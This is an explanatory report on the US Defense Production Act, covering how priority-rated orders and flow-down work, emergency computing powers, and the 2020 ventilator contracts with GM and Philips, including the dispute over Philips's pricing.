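# The Defense Production Act in the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 chip data request, and emergency powers over computing

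## What the Defense Production Act allows

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, US hospitals ran short of masks and gloves and feared running out of ventilators. Within a month the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had distributed most of the protective equipment in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies. According to *COVID-19* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states were asking for millions of N95 respirators, and demand far exceeded what the country could supply. These are close-fitting masks that filter at least 95% of airborne test particles. Federal agencies turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War. In 2021 a shortage of semiconductor chips was holding up car production, and on 24 September the Commerce Department published a request for information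 from companies along the chip supply chain. Replying was voluntary, but the department said it might use the DPA if companies refused.

Congress passed the act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could supply the Korean War. Four of its seven titles let the President requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and property loans. Congress dropped those four when it first renewed the act, in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The President can still use the act to decide whose order a factory fills first, but would need some other authority to seize the factory or cap its prices.

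### The three titles still in force

Title I covers priorities and allocations. Under its core provision, section 101 (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code), the President may require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and perform it ahead of its other contracts, if the President finds the company capable of the work. Such a contract is called a priority-rated order, and detailed regulations govern how a company must handle one. Officials can also give priority to a contract between two private firms, such as a contractor and its supplier, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee.

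Section 101 also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities by issuing an allocation order, which sets how much of a scarce resource each user gets. Section 102 bans hoarding. Once the President designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stock up to resell it above the market price.

Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their bank loans, buy their output, promise to buy it later, pay subsidies and install equipment in privately owned plants. Companies do not have to accept. Levin explains that, for purchases and subsidies, the President must personally determine that the product is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time unaided, and that Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. Congress must authorise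 actions above $50 million. The President can waive these conditions in a declared national emergency, and President Trump did so for the pandemic response on 27 March 2020.

Title III also needs an appropriation to have any effect. By Levin's count, Congress appropriated about $952 million to the fund that pays for it over the ten fiscal years to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion over the next six. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 provided another $10 billion for medical supplies, which agencies could spend under any of the three titles.

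Title VII contains the Act's definitions and general provisions. One of these, section 705, lets the President demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Congress added a sentence in 2003 confirming that this power covers studies of the industrial base. The President has delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which uses it for industrial base surveys that companies must answer. Officials must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company requests confidential treatment, disclosing its answers is a crime unless the President determines that keeping them secret would harm the national defense. The department did not use section 705 for its 2021 chip data request but held it in reserve.

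Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing firms coordinate their preparations or production with the President's approval and limited protection from antitrust law.

### How "national defense" came to include public health

All of these powers depend on the definition of "national defense". In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. Congress has widened it several times since, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. It added stockpiling and military aid to foreign nations in the 1953 renewal, and space in 1970. The 1994 amendment added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which extended the DPA to natural disasters and accidents. Congress added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland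 security in 2009.

The act's definition of national defense does not mention epidemics, but the 2003 amendment covers public health through critical infrastructure. The act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security. It counts economic security and public health or safety as parts of national security. President Biden's May 2022 determination on infant formula shows how far this reasoning can extend. A bacterial contamination scare had closed one factory in Michigan, disrupting the national supply of formula. Biden reasoned that the disruption undermined critical infrastructure that was essential to the national defense because it was essential to public health. A reform bill before Congress in 2026 would put more explicit emphasis on public health events.

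Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets administrations of both parties subsidise favoured industries. The Act's amendments partly support this complaint, though Congress last widened the definition in 2009. Since then, presidents have expanded the Act's use by applying the same wording to ventilators, infant formula, clean energy and minerals. A large data centre could also qualify under that wording if enough depended on it.

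### Who holds the powers

The act gives nearly all of its powers to the President. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, delegates the Title I powers to six cabinet secretaries, each responsible for part of the economy. Agriculture has food, Energy has all forms of energy, Transportation has civil transport, and Defense has water. HHS has health resources, which include drugs, medical devices, and health supplies, facilities and services. Commerce has all other materials, services and facilities, including industrial goods and semiconductors. Computing services also fall to Commerce because no other department is assigned them, though Energy has the electricity that runs them. The U.S. Code reprints the order under *Civilian personnel*.

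A secretary with authority over a sector can use Title I for a programme only after a written determination that the programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military programmes, the Secretary of Energy for energy programmes, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others. In a civilian health or computing emergency, Homeland Security therefore certifies the need, while another department controls the resource.

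The law firm Covington calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the DPA and stresses that it is in force whether or not there is an emergency. Presidents do adjust it. An order of March 2026 let the Energy Department directly use some energy powers that had belonged to the Commerce Department, and another in September extended certain energy powers to the Interior Department, according to a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

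### Invoking, delegating, ordering and paying

Journalists often write that a President has "used" or "invoked" the DPA, but either word can refer to any of four different events, all of which occurred in the spring of 2020.

On 18 March 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13909, which invoked the act by formally finding that the conditions for one of its powers existed. The order also delegated the Title I powers over medical resources to HHS. HHS had already held Title I authority over health resources since 2012, but according to GAO it had limited experience with the DPA before COVID-19. On 27 March, Executive Order 13911 delegated the Title III powers for the pandemic to HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, and gave Homeland Security the Title I powers over medical resources too. Neither order required any company to make or deliver anything.

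To compel a supplier, the government first issues it a rated order, which specifies what it must deliver and when. In April 2020 HHS used Title I to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors under a $489.4 million contract. Such orders don't require a presidential announcement. The Defense Department uses Title I most often. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated contracts and orders in about three months, for purposes such as building housing and restoring electrical systems.

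Title III spending works differently, by offering companies incentives. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans for up to $150 million to expand petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries. This is a subsidy, and refiners can decline it.

Counting all DPA actions together overstates how often the government compelled companies to act. GAO reported that agencies used the DPA "and other actions" over 100 times between March 2020 and September 2021. That total combines 73 rated contracts and orders, 60 projects and other actions to expand production, and one voluntary agreement. Some of the 60 had the same aims as Title III projects, but agencies carried them out under other authority.

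### Penalties, and protection for the supplier

Anyone who wilfully disobeys Title I, or an order under it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets these limits, which Congress has not changed since 1950. Section 705 sets the same maximum for wilfully refusing to supply information. Because the offence must be wilful, a manufacturer that tries to meet a rated order but misses the date has not committed it.

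The fine is trivial next to a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, as FEMA's rule *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (eCFR) restates. Such an injunction is a more serious threat, because a company that defied it would be in contempt of court.

A supplier that has to fill one customer's order first may miss a delivery date in its contract with another. Under section 707 of the act, no one is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results, directly or indirectly, from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later rules the order invalid. A hospital chain whose ventilators went to the government instead could not recover its losses from the manufacturer, and section 707 gives it no compensation from anyone else. Lawyers disagree about whether the section also protects a manufacturer against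 claims by people injured by a product it was compelled to make.

The section also bars a supplier from setting higher prices or different terms for a rated order than for comparable unrated work. This is the closest thing to price control left in the act, but it is weak because the government still pays the market price, even if that price has tripled.

### Controlling the civilian market

Congress added section 101(b) in 1952 to keep Title I mostly out of the civilian market, and rewrote it a year later in the same renewal that ended requisition and price control. The President may use section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in that market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship".

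An ordinary rated order does not require these findings. HHS can buy ventilators ahead of other customers without them, but it needs them to decide which hospitals across the country may buy masks, and how many. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute's wording is narrower.

Under the 2012 order, the secretary responsible for the resource makes the findings and submits them for the President's approval, but in practice presidents have made them directly and briefly. In one sentence of his order of 18 March 2020, Trump found that all health and medical resources needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the test. He left HHS to add further items. He made a similar finding for meat and poultry six weeks later, as Biden did for infant formula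 ingredients in 2022. In all three documents, the President described a disruption or strain on supply but did not argue separately that the hardship test was met. These examples suggest that the requirement barely delays a determined President.

Section 101(b) applies less clearly to services than to goods. It refers to "material", and the act's definition of materials covers products and components, but covers services only where they are ancillary to using those items. A shipment of chips fits that definition more easily than computing time rented from a data centre.

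Most of the act is temporary. Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, Titles I, III and VII, apart from a few sections, expire on a fixed date unless Congress extends it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, with occasional lapses, the latest in the autumn of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date then in force. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension in its text of the autumn 2026 stopgap funding bill, and the resulting law funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 707 and the section on voluntary agreements are among the few that are permanent, so a supplier that obeyed an order before a lapse keeps its protection afterwards.

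## How a priority-rated order works

Section 101 requires companies to put rated contracts first but leaves the procedure to regulations. In 2009 Congress called for published rules for both emergencies and ordinary times. Commerce's rules for industrial goods are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). HHS's rules for health resources are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024). The two sets are nearly identical, though HHS did not finalize its rules until after the pandemic.

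Suppose HHS orders respirator filters from an American factory to refill the Strategic National Stockpile.

### What the order must contain

A priority-rated order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, the signature of someone authorised to place rated orders, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulations. The delivery date must be a specific date, not "as soon as possible", because the supplier uses it to work out which other orders, if any, it has to delay.

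The rating consists of a priority level, DO or DX, and a symbol identifying the government programme. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The symbol does not affect the order's rank. The stockpile's symbol is M2, so the filter order would normally be rated DO-M2.

Departments restrict the use of DX ratings. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order issued in August, reserves them for programmes of the highest national priority. At HHS, the assistant secretary for preparedness can approve DO ratings, but only the Secretary can approve DX ratings.

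Officials can also add a rating to an order they have already placed. The supplier must then give the order preference from the day it receives the change. HHS added a rating to an order for respirator masks during the pandemic, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a review published in June 2025. During the act's lapse in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not add ratings to unrated contracts or issue new rated ones, but existing rated contracts were still binding, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* by the law firm Haynes Boone. Agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under framework contracts that they had rated before the lapse.

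### Accepting or refusing the order

The factory has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, HHS can set a shorter limit, usually two working days, by adding an extra statement to the order. The limit can be as short as six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if it is imminent. These deadlines apply only to the reply, so a factory that accepts within six hours may still deliver months later.

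The factory must generally accept a rated order, even if unrated customers ordered first. But it must refuse a delivery date it cannot meet. It must also refuse a DO order that would delay any rated order it has already accepted, and a DX order that would delay a DX order it has already accepted. Each time, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. These rules stop a supplier from promising the same output to two government buyers.

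The factory may also turn an order down, provided it does not discriminate among customers, if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or cannot perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government;
- accepting would break another rule or order under the DPA.

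The Commerce Department's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), gives the same grounds.

The buyer must meet the supplier's regular terms, so the two sides still negotiate a price. The supplier may not charge extra for rated work, but it does not have to charge less or offer better terms, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

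The exemption for items a company makes for its own use is narrow. If the company has sold any of them in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of output it sold, whichever is greater. A technology company that makes chips only for its own data centres could refuse an order for them, but if it had recently sold a few, it would have to accept orders for at least that many.

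Lawyers disagree about how much protection a company has when it doesn't normally supply the item ordered. Under the regulations as written, a carmaker that has never sold ventilators could refuse to make them. But the department in charge can override any ground for refusal, including this one, and the statute requires only that the President find the company capable of the work. The question came up in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to obtain the AI company Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms.

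Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act broadly, as letting the government make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, argues that Congress would have had to write such a power clearly into the law, and did not. Rozenshtein expects the government's case to weaken the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

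It can be unclear what counts as an existing product. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government could argue that Claude without those restrictions is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it offers no such product to anyone. Even if it were the same product, Anthropic could cite its regular terms of sale as a ground for refusing the order, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

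### Which order goes first

Say the factory makes 1,000 filters a week and has orders for 1,300, all due this Friday: 200 rated DX, 400 rated DO and 700 unrated. It ships all 600 filters for the rated orders and 400 for the unrated ones, and the other 300 ship later. If the only filters ready in time are already boxed for an unrated customer, the factory must divert them to the rated orders.

The ratings change only which customers wait. Without them, the factory would still have shipped 1,000 filters and left 300 ordered filters unmade, but it could have chosen whose orders to delay. It might have favoured its oldest or highest-paying customers and left HHS short.

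The factory has to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss a rated order's delivery date, so it does not always have to make DX filters first. If the DX order were due a week later and next week's schedule had room for it, the factory could ship the 400 DO filters and 600 unrated ones this Friday.

If a second DX order came in for 700 filters due the same Friday, the factory would have to accept it, because it can make all 900 DX filters in time. It could then make only 100 of the 400 DO filters by Friday, and none of the unrated ones. The factory would have to tell its DO customers about the delay immediately, giving the reasons and a new date. If it told them by phone, it would have to confirm in writing within one working day. As GAO notes, a rating does not guarantee delivery on a given date, even for a customer whose order the factory has already accepted.

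A priority rating does not enable the factory to make 1,300 filters in a week. The factory also cannot use HHS's rating to get a new machine ahead of other buyers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs specific permission from Commerce or another authorised agency before it can place rated orders for production equipment or most plant expansion. A government that wants more filters has to pay for more capacity, either through Title III or a contract large enough to justify the investment.

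### Passing the rating to suppliers

The factory must order the resin for the rated filters under the same ratings, and the resin supplier must do the same with its own suppliers, a process called flow-down. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* (2024) gives the example of a company with a rated order for a navigation system, which must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors inside. If the original order carries a short emergency deadline for a reply, that deadline also applies to the orders placed down the chain.

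The factory may not use the ratings to get resin for its 700 unrated filters. It can buy all its resin on one purchase order, but it must list the rated quantities separately, and the supplier gives preference only to those. It also may not stockpile rated resin or order it earlier than needed. *Title I*, from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), tells companies to place rated orders just in time for manufacturing, to reduce the disruption to everyone else.

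If the factory can't buy resin in time, it must use its own stock. It then has 90 days to place a rated order to replace what it used. That order can carry only a DO rating, even if the order for the filters was rated DX. The factory can leave the rating off small purchases if it can get the goods on time without one. The cut-off for industrial goods is $125,000 or half of a federal purchasing threshold, whichever is greater.

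Flow-down works only if every company in the chain recognises the rating and copies it onto its next order. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony by GAO's contracting director to a House subcommittee, reports that the Defense Department found its industry partners did not always understand how to apply ratings through the supply chain. HHS officials described the same problem to GAO, and both departments said their own programme offices were also confused. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, said its members had seen ratings fail to reach lower-tier suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on.

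GAO does not estimate how often this happens. A break in the chain is easy to miss because a supplier that receives an unrated order has no reason to treat it differently from any other order. The Defense Department rates every procurement contract it signs, so if its regular contractors lose track of ratings, companies that receive a rated order for the first time in an emergency will probably do worse.

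Agencies have responded mainly with training. HHS held a class for its contracting officials in February 2022, and since the pandemic it has trained companies individually when they receive a rated order. The Defense Department told GAO that it was revising its manual and a training course. Commerce also changed the wording of its rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the edition in force during the pandemic, required companies to include the rating on each successive order. Since 2024 the rule has explicitly required all four elements. One of these is the statement identifying the regulation a supplier must follow, which may be the only explanation given to a supplier that has never seen a code like DO-M2.

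The Department of Energy's August 2026 order suggests that even large contractors can be unsure about ratings. It requires the agency responsible for nuclear weapons to tell the companies that run its sites which ratings apply, and to deal promptly with their questions when a rating seems to be missing. Some companies further down the supply chain set out the rules themselves. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), from the US chip foundry SkyWater Technology, warns that an injunction could make a supplier stop all other work until it has completed its rated orders.

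### When the supplier is abroad

HHS's regulation applies to transactions in US states, territories and possessions and the District of Columbia. If the factory orders its resin from a company abroad, a rating on the order has no legal force there, so the supplier can fill the order in its usual turn or sell the resin to someone who pays more.

If the foreign supplier halves its shipments, the factory has enough resin for only 500 filters. It ships all 200 DX filters and 300 of the DO filters, and delays the other 100 DO filters and all 700 unrated ones. The ratings still determine who gets the 500 filters, but they don't increase the supply of resin.

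An American resin maker with the same shortage would have had to supply enough resin for all 600 rated filters if its total output covered them and it had no competing rated orders. Its unrated customers would have received less than they ordered. One of them might make tubing for hospitals, so a rating that protects one medical product can delay another.

The US government can sometimes help with foreign suppliers. Companies can ask Commerce for help getting items from Canada, and the Defense Department has security of supply arrangements with other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security added nine countries to its list of these arrangements in 2024, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The nine did not include Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC is based. The regulation covers both routes under military assistance, so they may do little for a company making filters for hospitals.

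### When many orders carry a rating

A rating helps a buyer only against orders with a lower rating or none. If the orders for all 700 unrated filters in the original example were given DO ratings, the factory would still ship 1,000 filters and leave 300 waiting. It would fill the DX orders for 200 filters first, then the DO orders by delivery date. If two DO orders were due on the same day, it would fill the one it had received first, so a hospital with an urgent need could have to wait behind a less urgent buyer that had ordered a day earlier.

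Ratings are very common in military procurement. GAO counted more than 2.5 million rated orders across the government in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. The Defense Department placed about 2.1 million, which it estimated from the number of prime contracts it awarded. The Energy Department placed about 412,000, nearly all for missile programmes, while HHS placed 82 and Commerce 13.

It is hard to tell from these totals how often ratings changed what a company did. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can generally track the ratings they place, but cannot see whether a company had to move other orders to comply. A rating on a warship part that no civilian customer wants may have no effect. HHS's 82 ratings could well have displaced more civilian orders each, because hospitals and states wanted the same goods.

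A company that cannot reconcile its rated orders, or a customer that objects to a delay, can ask the government for "special priorities assistance." The applicant must show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. Officials can speed up a delivery, look for another supplier, help settle which order should go first, or allow the company to put ratings on items it could not normally rate. They may refuse to help an applicant that wants a lower price or an advantage over its competitors.

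A company can separately ask HHS for an exception if a rule causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position do not suffer. It must keep complying while it waits, unless HHS grants interim relief in writing. If HHS denies the request, the company has 45 business days to appeal, or 15 if the case concerns an emergency order.

Case-by-case help is less effective when a whole industry runs short of the same input. Early in the pandemic, more than ten companies with priority ratings were simultaneously trying to buy meltblown fabric, a material used in N95 respirators and ventilators. Competing orders for vaccine inputs later caused similar problems. The ratings were valid but could not increase the supply of fabric, and the regulations' tie-breakers are not based on which product patients need most. In the spring of 2020, HHS, the Defense Department, FEMA, Commerce and other agencies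 began meeting to discuss how a new rating might affect suppliers. By 2025, an interagency group was reviewing requests for health ratings monthly, or more often if needed.

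## Ventilators: rated contracts with companies already increasing production

HHS put priority ratings on nine contracts for about 181,000 ventilators. The contracts were worth $2.34 billion, more than 70% of the value of all the rated medical contracts that GAO identified through September 2020. Other requests for ratings went through an interagency review, but FEMA officials told GAO that the ventilator ratings did not, because the President approved them directly by memorandum.

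### From reluctance to the first contracts

Trump invoked the act on 18 March 2020 but did not want to use it. In the ABC News report *Defense Production Act could help amid coronavirus, even as President Trump resists*, Gittleson (2020) writes that on 22 March Trump likened compelling companies to nationalisation and suggested that reporters ask someone in Venezuela how that had worked out. The comparison was loose, since the act no longer allowed seizures. On 24 March Trump said that the threat of the act was "great leverage" and that companies were already doing what the government asked. The same day, FEMA's administrator announced that the government would use the act to obtain 60,000 test kits, but an agency spokesperson then said that FEMA had bought them without it.

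Governors, members of Congress and 16 state attorneys general pressed Trump to go further. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said businesses would welcome it. Steve Ganyard, a former State Department official, warned that federal involvement could slow production and thought it better to "just write a check". Kaitlin Wowak, who studies supply chains, pointed out that converting a factory takes time whether or not the government orders it. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that, as of 25 March, the administration had not publicly directed any company to act under the 18 March order.

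Trump changed course on 27 March. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* directed HHS Secretary Alex Azar to use any authority available under the act to make General Motors (GM) accept, perform and prioritise contracts for ventilators. The memorandum let Azar decide how many ventilators to order and gave no price or delivery date, so GM still had no order to fill. In a White House statement that day, Trump called the negotiations with GM productive but complained that "GM was wasting time".

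On 2 April, Trump issued a second memorandum, *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding the Purchase of Ventilators*. He directed HHS to help six established medical manufacturers get materials: General Electric, Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed, Philips and Vyaire. He did not order the companies to make anything, and in a separate White House statement he thanked them for increasing production.

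The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2020) noted the next day that ratings already flowed down to suppliers under HHS's rules. The memorandum therefore gave HHS no new power over suppliers. To use its existing power, HHS needed to sign rated contracts with the six companies. Wiggin and Dana also inferred from GM's absence from the list that GM would not get a priority order, but HHS announced one for GM five days later.

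HHS announced the GM contract on 8 April, making it the first rated ventilator contract to be made public. GAO dates seven of the other eight between 7 and 14 April and GM's to 4 May, but warns that it could not verify every date. It values the GM contract at $476.1 million, slightly less than HHS had announced.

The terms of three of the contracts appear below. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020) and HME News' *DHHS awards vent contract to Philips* reported the first two, and HHS (2020) announced the third.

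| Contractor | Ventilators | Total price | Price per machine | Delivery schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, with Ventec | 30,000 | $489.4 million | about $16,300 | 6,132 by 1 June, the rest by the end of August |
| Philips | 43,000 | $646.7 million | about $15,000 | 2,500 by the end of May, the rest by the end of December |
| General Electric, with Ford | 50,000 | $336 million | about $6,700 | all by 13 July |

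### What GM had begun, and what the order added

GM was already preparing to build ventilators when Trump signed the first memorandum. A week earlier, it had announced that it would lend its purchasing, logistics and manufacturing expertise to Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle (General Motors, *Joint Statement on Collaboration to Increase Ventilator Production*, 2020). On the day of the memorandum, the two companies said that GM would build Ventec's machines at its plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and that they expected to ship the first in April (General Motors, *Ventec Life Systems and GM Partner to Mass Produce Critical Care Ventilators*, 2020). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020) described GM as within weeks of starting production. Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had indicated it would go ahead whether or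 not the government compelled it to.

General Motors (2020) announced that mass production began on 14 April, six days after HHS made the contract public. GM could not have converted a car electronics plant in six days, so most of the preparation must have come before the contract, and some of it before the memorandum.

The order could still have helped GM in other ways, most obviously by letting it pass a rating on to its parts suppliers. But according to IndyCar (2020), the racing series for which GM's Chevrolet brand makes engines, GM found hundreds of parts in little more than a week through its existing supplier relationships. Much of that search probably took place before GM had a rating. The rating may have mattered more in the following months, when GM needed a steady flow of parts, though by then other ventilator makers had ratings too.

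The contract also guaranteed GM a buyer. On 27 March the companies planned to make more than 10,000 ventilators a month, but only "depending on the needs of the federal government", according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Producing Critical Care Ventilators with Ventec Life Systems* (2020). The contract was a firm order for 30,000. However, HHS did not need the DPA to place a firm order. It also bought ventilators from Hamilton Medical, which is not on GAO's list of rated contracts.

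Trump had also put political pressure on GM, complaining that it was stalling and wanted too much money, while GM officials said they planned to produce the ventilators at cost, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. The final price of about $16,300 each was slightly below the $16,800 that a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs for the same device a year earlier, so any discount the order won was small compared with the pre-pandemic price.

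The order may have sped up the talks. HHS announced the GM contract 12 days after the memorandum. But Philips went from first offer to signed contract in 14 days, and Trump never ordered Philips to accept one. This suggests that the order saved days or perhaps a few weeks, though the comparison is rough because GM's talks had started before the memorandum and GM was new to making ventilators.

Because GM was willing, the government never had to test in court whether the act can make a carmaker build ventilators.

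### Philips had agreed terms before the second memorandum

Philips, a Dutch company with ventilator factories in Pennsylvania and California, started even earlier. It approached governments in February 2020 and began increasing production in March, according to its statement on the contract's early end (Philips (2020)). On 24 March it offered the US government 43,000 ventilators at $15,000 each. HHS authorised it to proceed on those terms on 30 March, three days before Trump signed the second memorandum, and signed the contract on 7 April. These dates come from emails that Philips gave to the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy, which published them in *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management* (2020).

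The second memorandum therefore cannot be why Philips agreed to supply the machines. The rated contract did help Philips buy parts, and it included an advance payment. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser who led the negotiations, had promised Philips half the price in advance, but HHS's contracting staff cut this to 10%, or about $65 million.

Philips planned to double its output by May and quadruple it by the third quarter, according to MassDevice's *Philips to double U.S. ventilator production by May*. The company later said it had reached the fourfold increase in five months, after adding production lines and hiring hundreds of people. A guaranteed sale of 43,000 ventilators must have made that investment easier to justify, but an unrated contract of the same size would also have guaranteed the sale.

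### Most of the machines arrived after the first peak

The number of COVID-19 patients in US hospitals first peaked in April 2020. By mid-month GM had delivered its first ten ventilators, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. The first went to two hospitals in the Chicago area, Respiratory Therapy (2020) reported. HHS expected about 41,000 machines from all its contracts by the end of May, and more than 187,000 in total. Even on schedule, more than three-quarters of the machines would arrive at least six weeks after the peak.

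This was fast by industrial standards, since most ventilator plants made only tens of machines a week, according to ASME. GM delivered its 30,000th ventilator on schedule on 31 August, after 154 days of completing one about every seven minutes, according to General Motors (2020). Ford also finished its 50,000, but HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) reported this only on 2 September, seven weeks after the original deadline. The two carmakers' plants supplied about 44% of the ventilators HHS had ordered under ratings. The carmakers had excess capacity at the time, according to GAO. In a year of normal car sales, production on that scale would have displaced much more other work.

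By the end of August the government had more ventilators than it wanted. HHS told Philips to stop after 12,300 machines, the number scheduled by then, and cancelled the other 30,700. It also ended smaller contracts with Hamilton and Vyaire. HHS said the Strategic National Stockpile was full, with nearly 120,000 ventilators ready to send out, according to KFF Health News' *With Stockpile Full, HHS Cancels Ventilator Contracts*.

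That figure equals about two-thirds of the ventilators HHS ordered under rated contracts, so most of the new machines had probably gone into storage. It is only a rough count of unused new machines, because it may include ventilators that the stockpile held before the pandemic and leaves out any that hospitals had already received.

Officials told GAO that nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts had arrived by September 2020. "Nearly all" probably refers to the reduced orders, because it cannot be true of the original ones. The Philips cancellation alone left at most about 150,000 ventilators, or 83%, and HHS had also cut short its rated contract with Vyaire. In the body of GAO's report, an HHS official says only that the majority had arrived and that the department had reduced two contracts because demand had fallen. HHS did not give GAO the new quantities.

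The ventilators counted in the total also differed in how severely ill a patient they could treat. *The US Strategic National Stockpile (SNS) Ventilators in COVID-19* (2020), a comparison in the medical journal *CHEST*, classes the GM and Philips EV300 models as full-function ventilators. It classes the Ford machine, which was less than half the price, as a transport ventilator. It lists several others, including models from Medtronic, ResMed and Zoll, as suitable only for less severely ill patients.

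The surplus does not show that ordering so many ventilators was a mistake. In March, a FEMA official feared that the government would run out, and nobody knew how many waves of infection would follow. A much larger wave came that winter. But during the April peak, hospitals had to rely mainly on existing machines.

### Did HHS overpay Philips?

The House subcommittee's Democratic staff argued that HHS could have got ventilators from Philips sooner and at a much lower price. In 2014 HHS had paid the company about $14 million to develop a ventilator for the stockpile, with an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each. After several delays, HHS took up the option in September 2019, and the first 2,500 were due in June 2020. Philips offered to speed up deliveries on 21 January 2020, the day officials announced the first US case of COVID-19. HHS took six weeks to reply. On 11 March it agreed to a contract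 change that Philips had suggested would help, but the change removed every deadline before September 2022.

HHS then bought the EV300 model at almost five times the price. The staff called the two models functionally identical and pointed out that they had the same screen, although Philips had promoted the EV300's screen as easier for clinicians to use. They multiplied the $11,720 price difference by 43,000 machines to estimate the possible waste at $504 million.

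Philips (2020) rejected the conclusions and denied raising prices to benefit from the crisis. It said the EV300 package that HHS chose, with a stand and accessories, had a list price of more than $21,000, so $15,000 was a discount even though it included part of the cost of faster delivery. It described the 2014 deal as mainly a research contract, with a one-time option to buy at well below commercial rates. Fox News reported that two Republican committee members, James Comer and Michael Cloud, accused the Democrats of politicising a successful effort to secure ventilators.

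The $504 million estimate is probably too high. It assumes that Philips would have sold another 43,000 machines at the price it had agreed to for 10,000. The staff cited a clause that let the government add products to the 2014 contract as needs arose, but it is far from clear that HHS could have used it to more than quintuple the order at the same price. The *CHEST* comparison also casts some doubt on whether the models were equivalent, because it lists a Philips "EVO" among the ventilators for less severely ill patients. But the staff found that Philips's specification sheets listed two more ventilation modes for the commercial version of the Evo than for the EV300.

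Sales of the EV300 itself offer a better comparison. Between December 2019 and May 2020, Philips sold 5,339 of them to 92 other US buyers, none of whom paid more than HHS. A buyer in Florida paid $10,400 each for 155, and one in Missouri paid $9,327 for a single machine. At the Florida price, HHS's order would have cost about $198 million less. The accessories and delivery schedule may explain some of that gap, but HHS ordered far more machines than anyone else and might have expected the lowest price.

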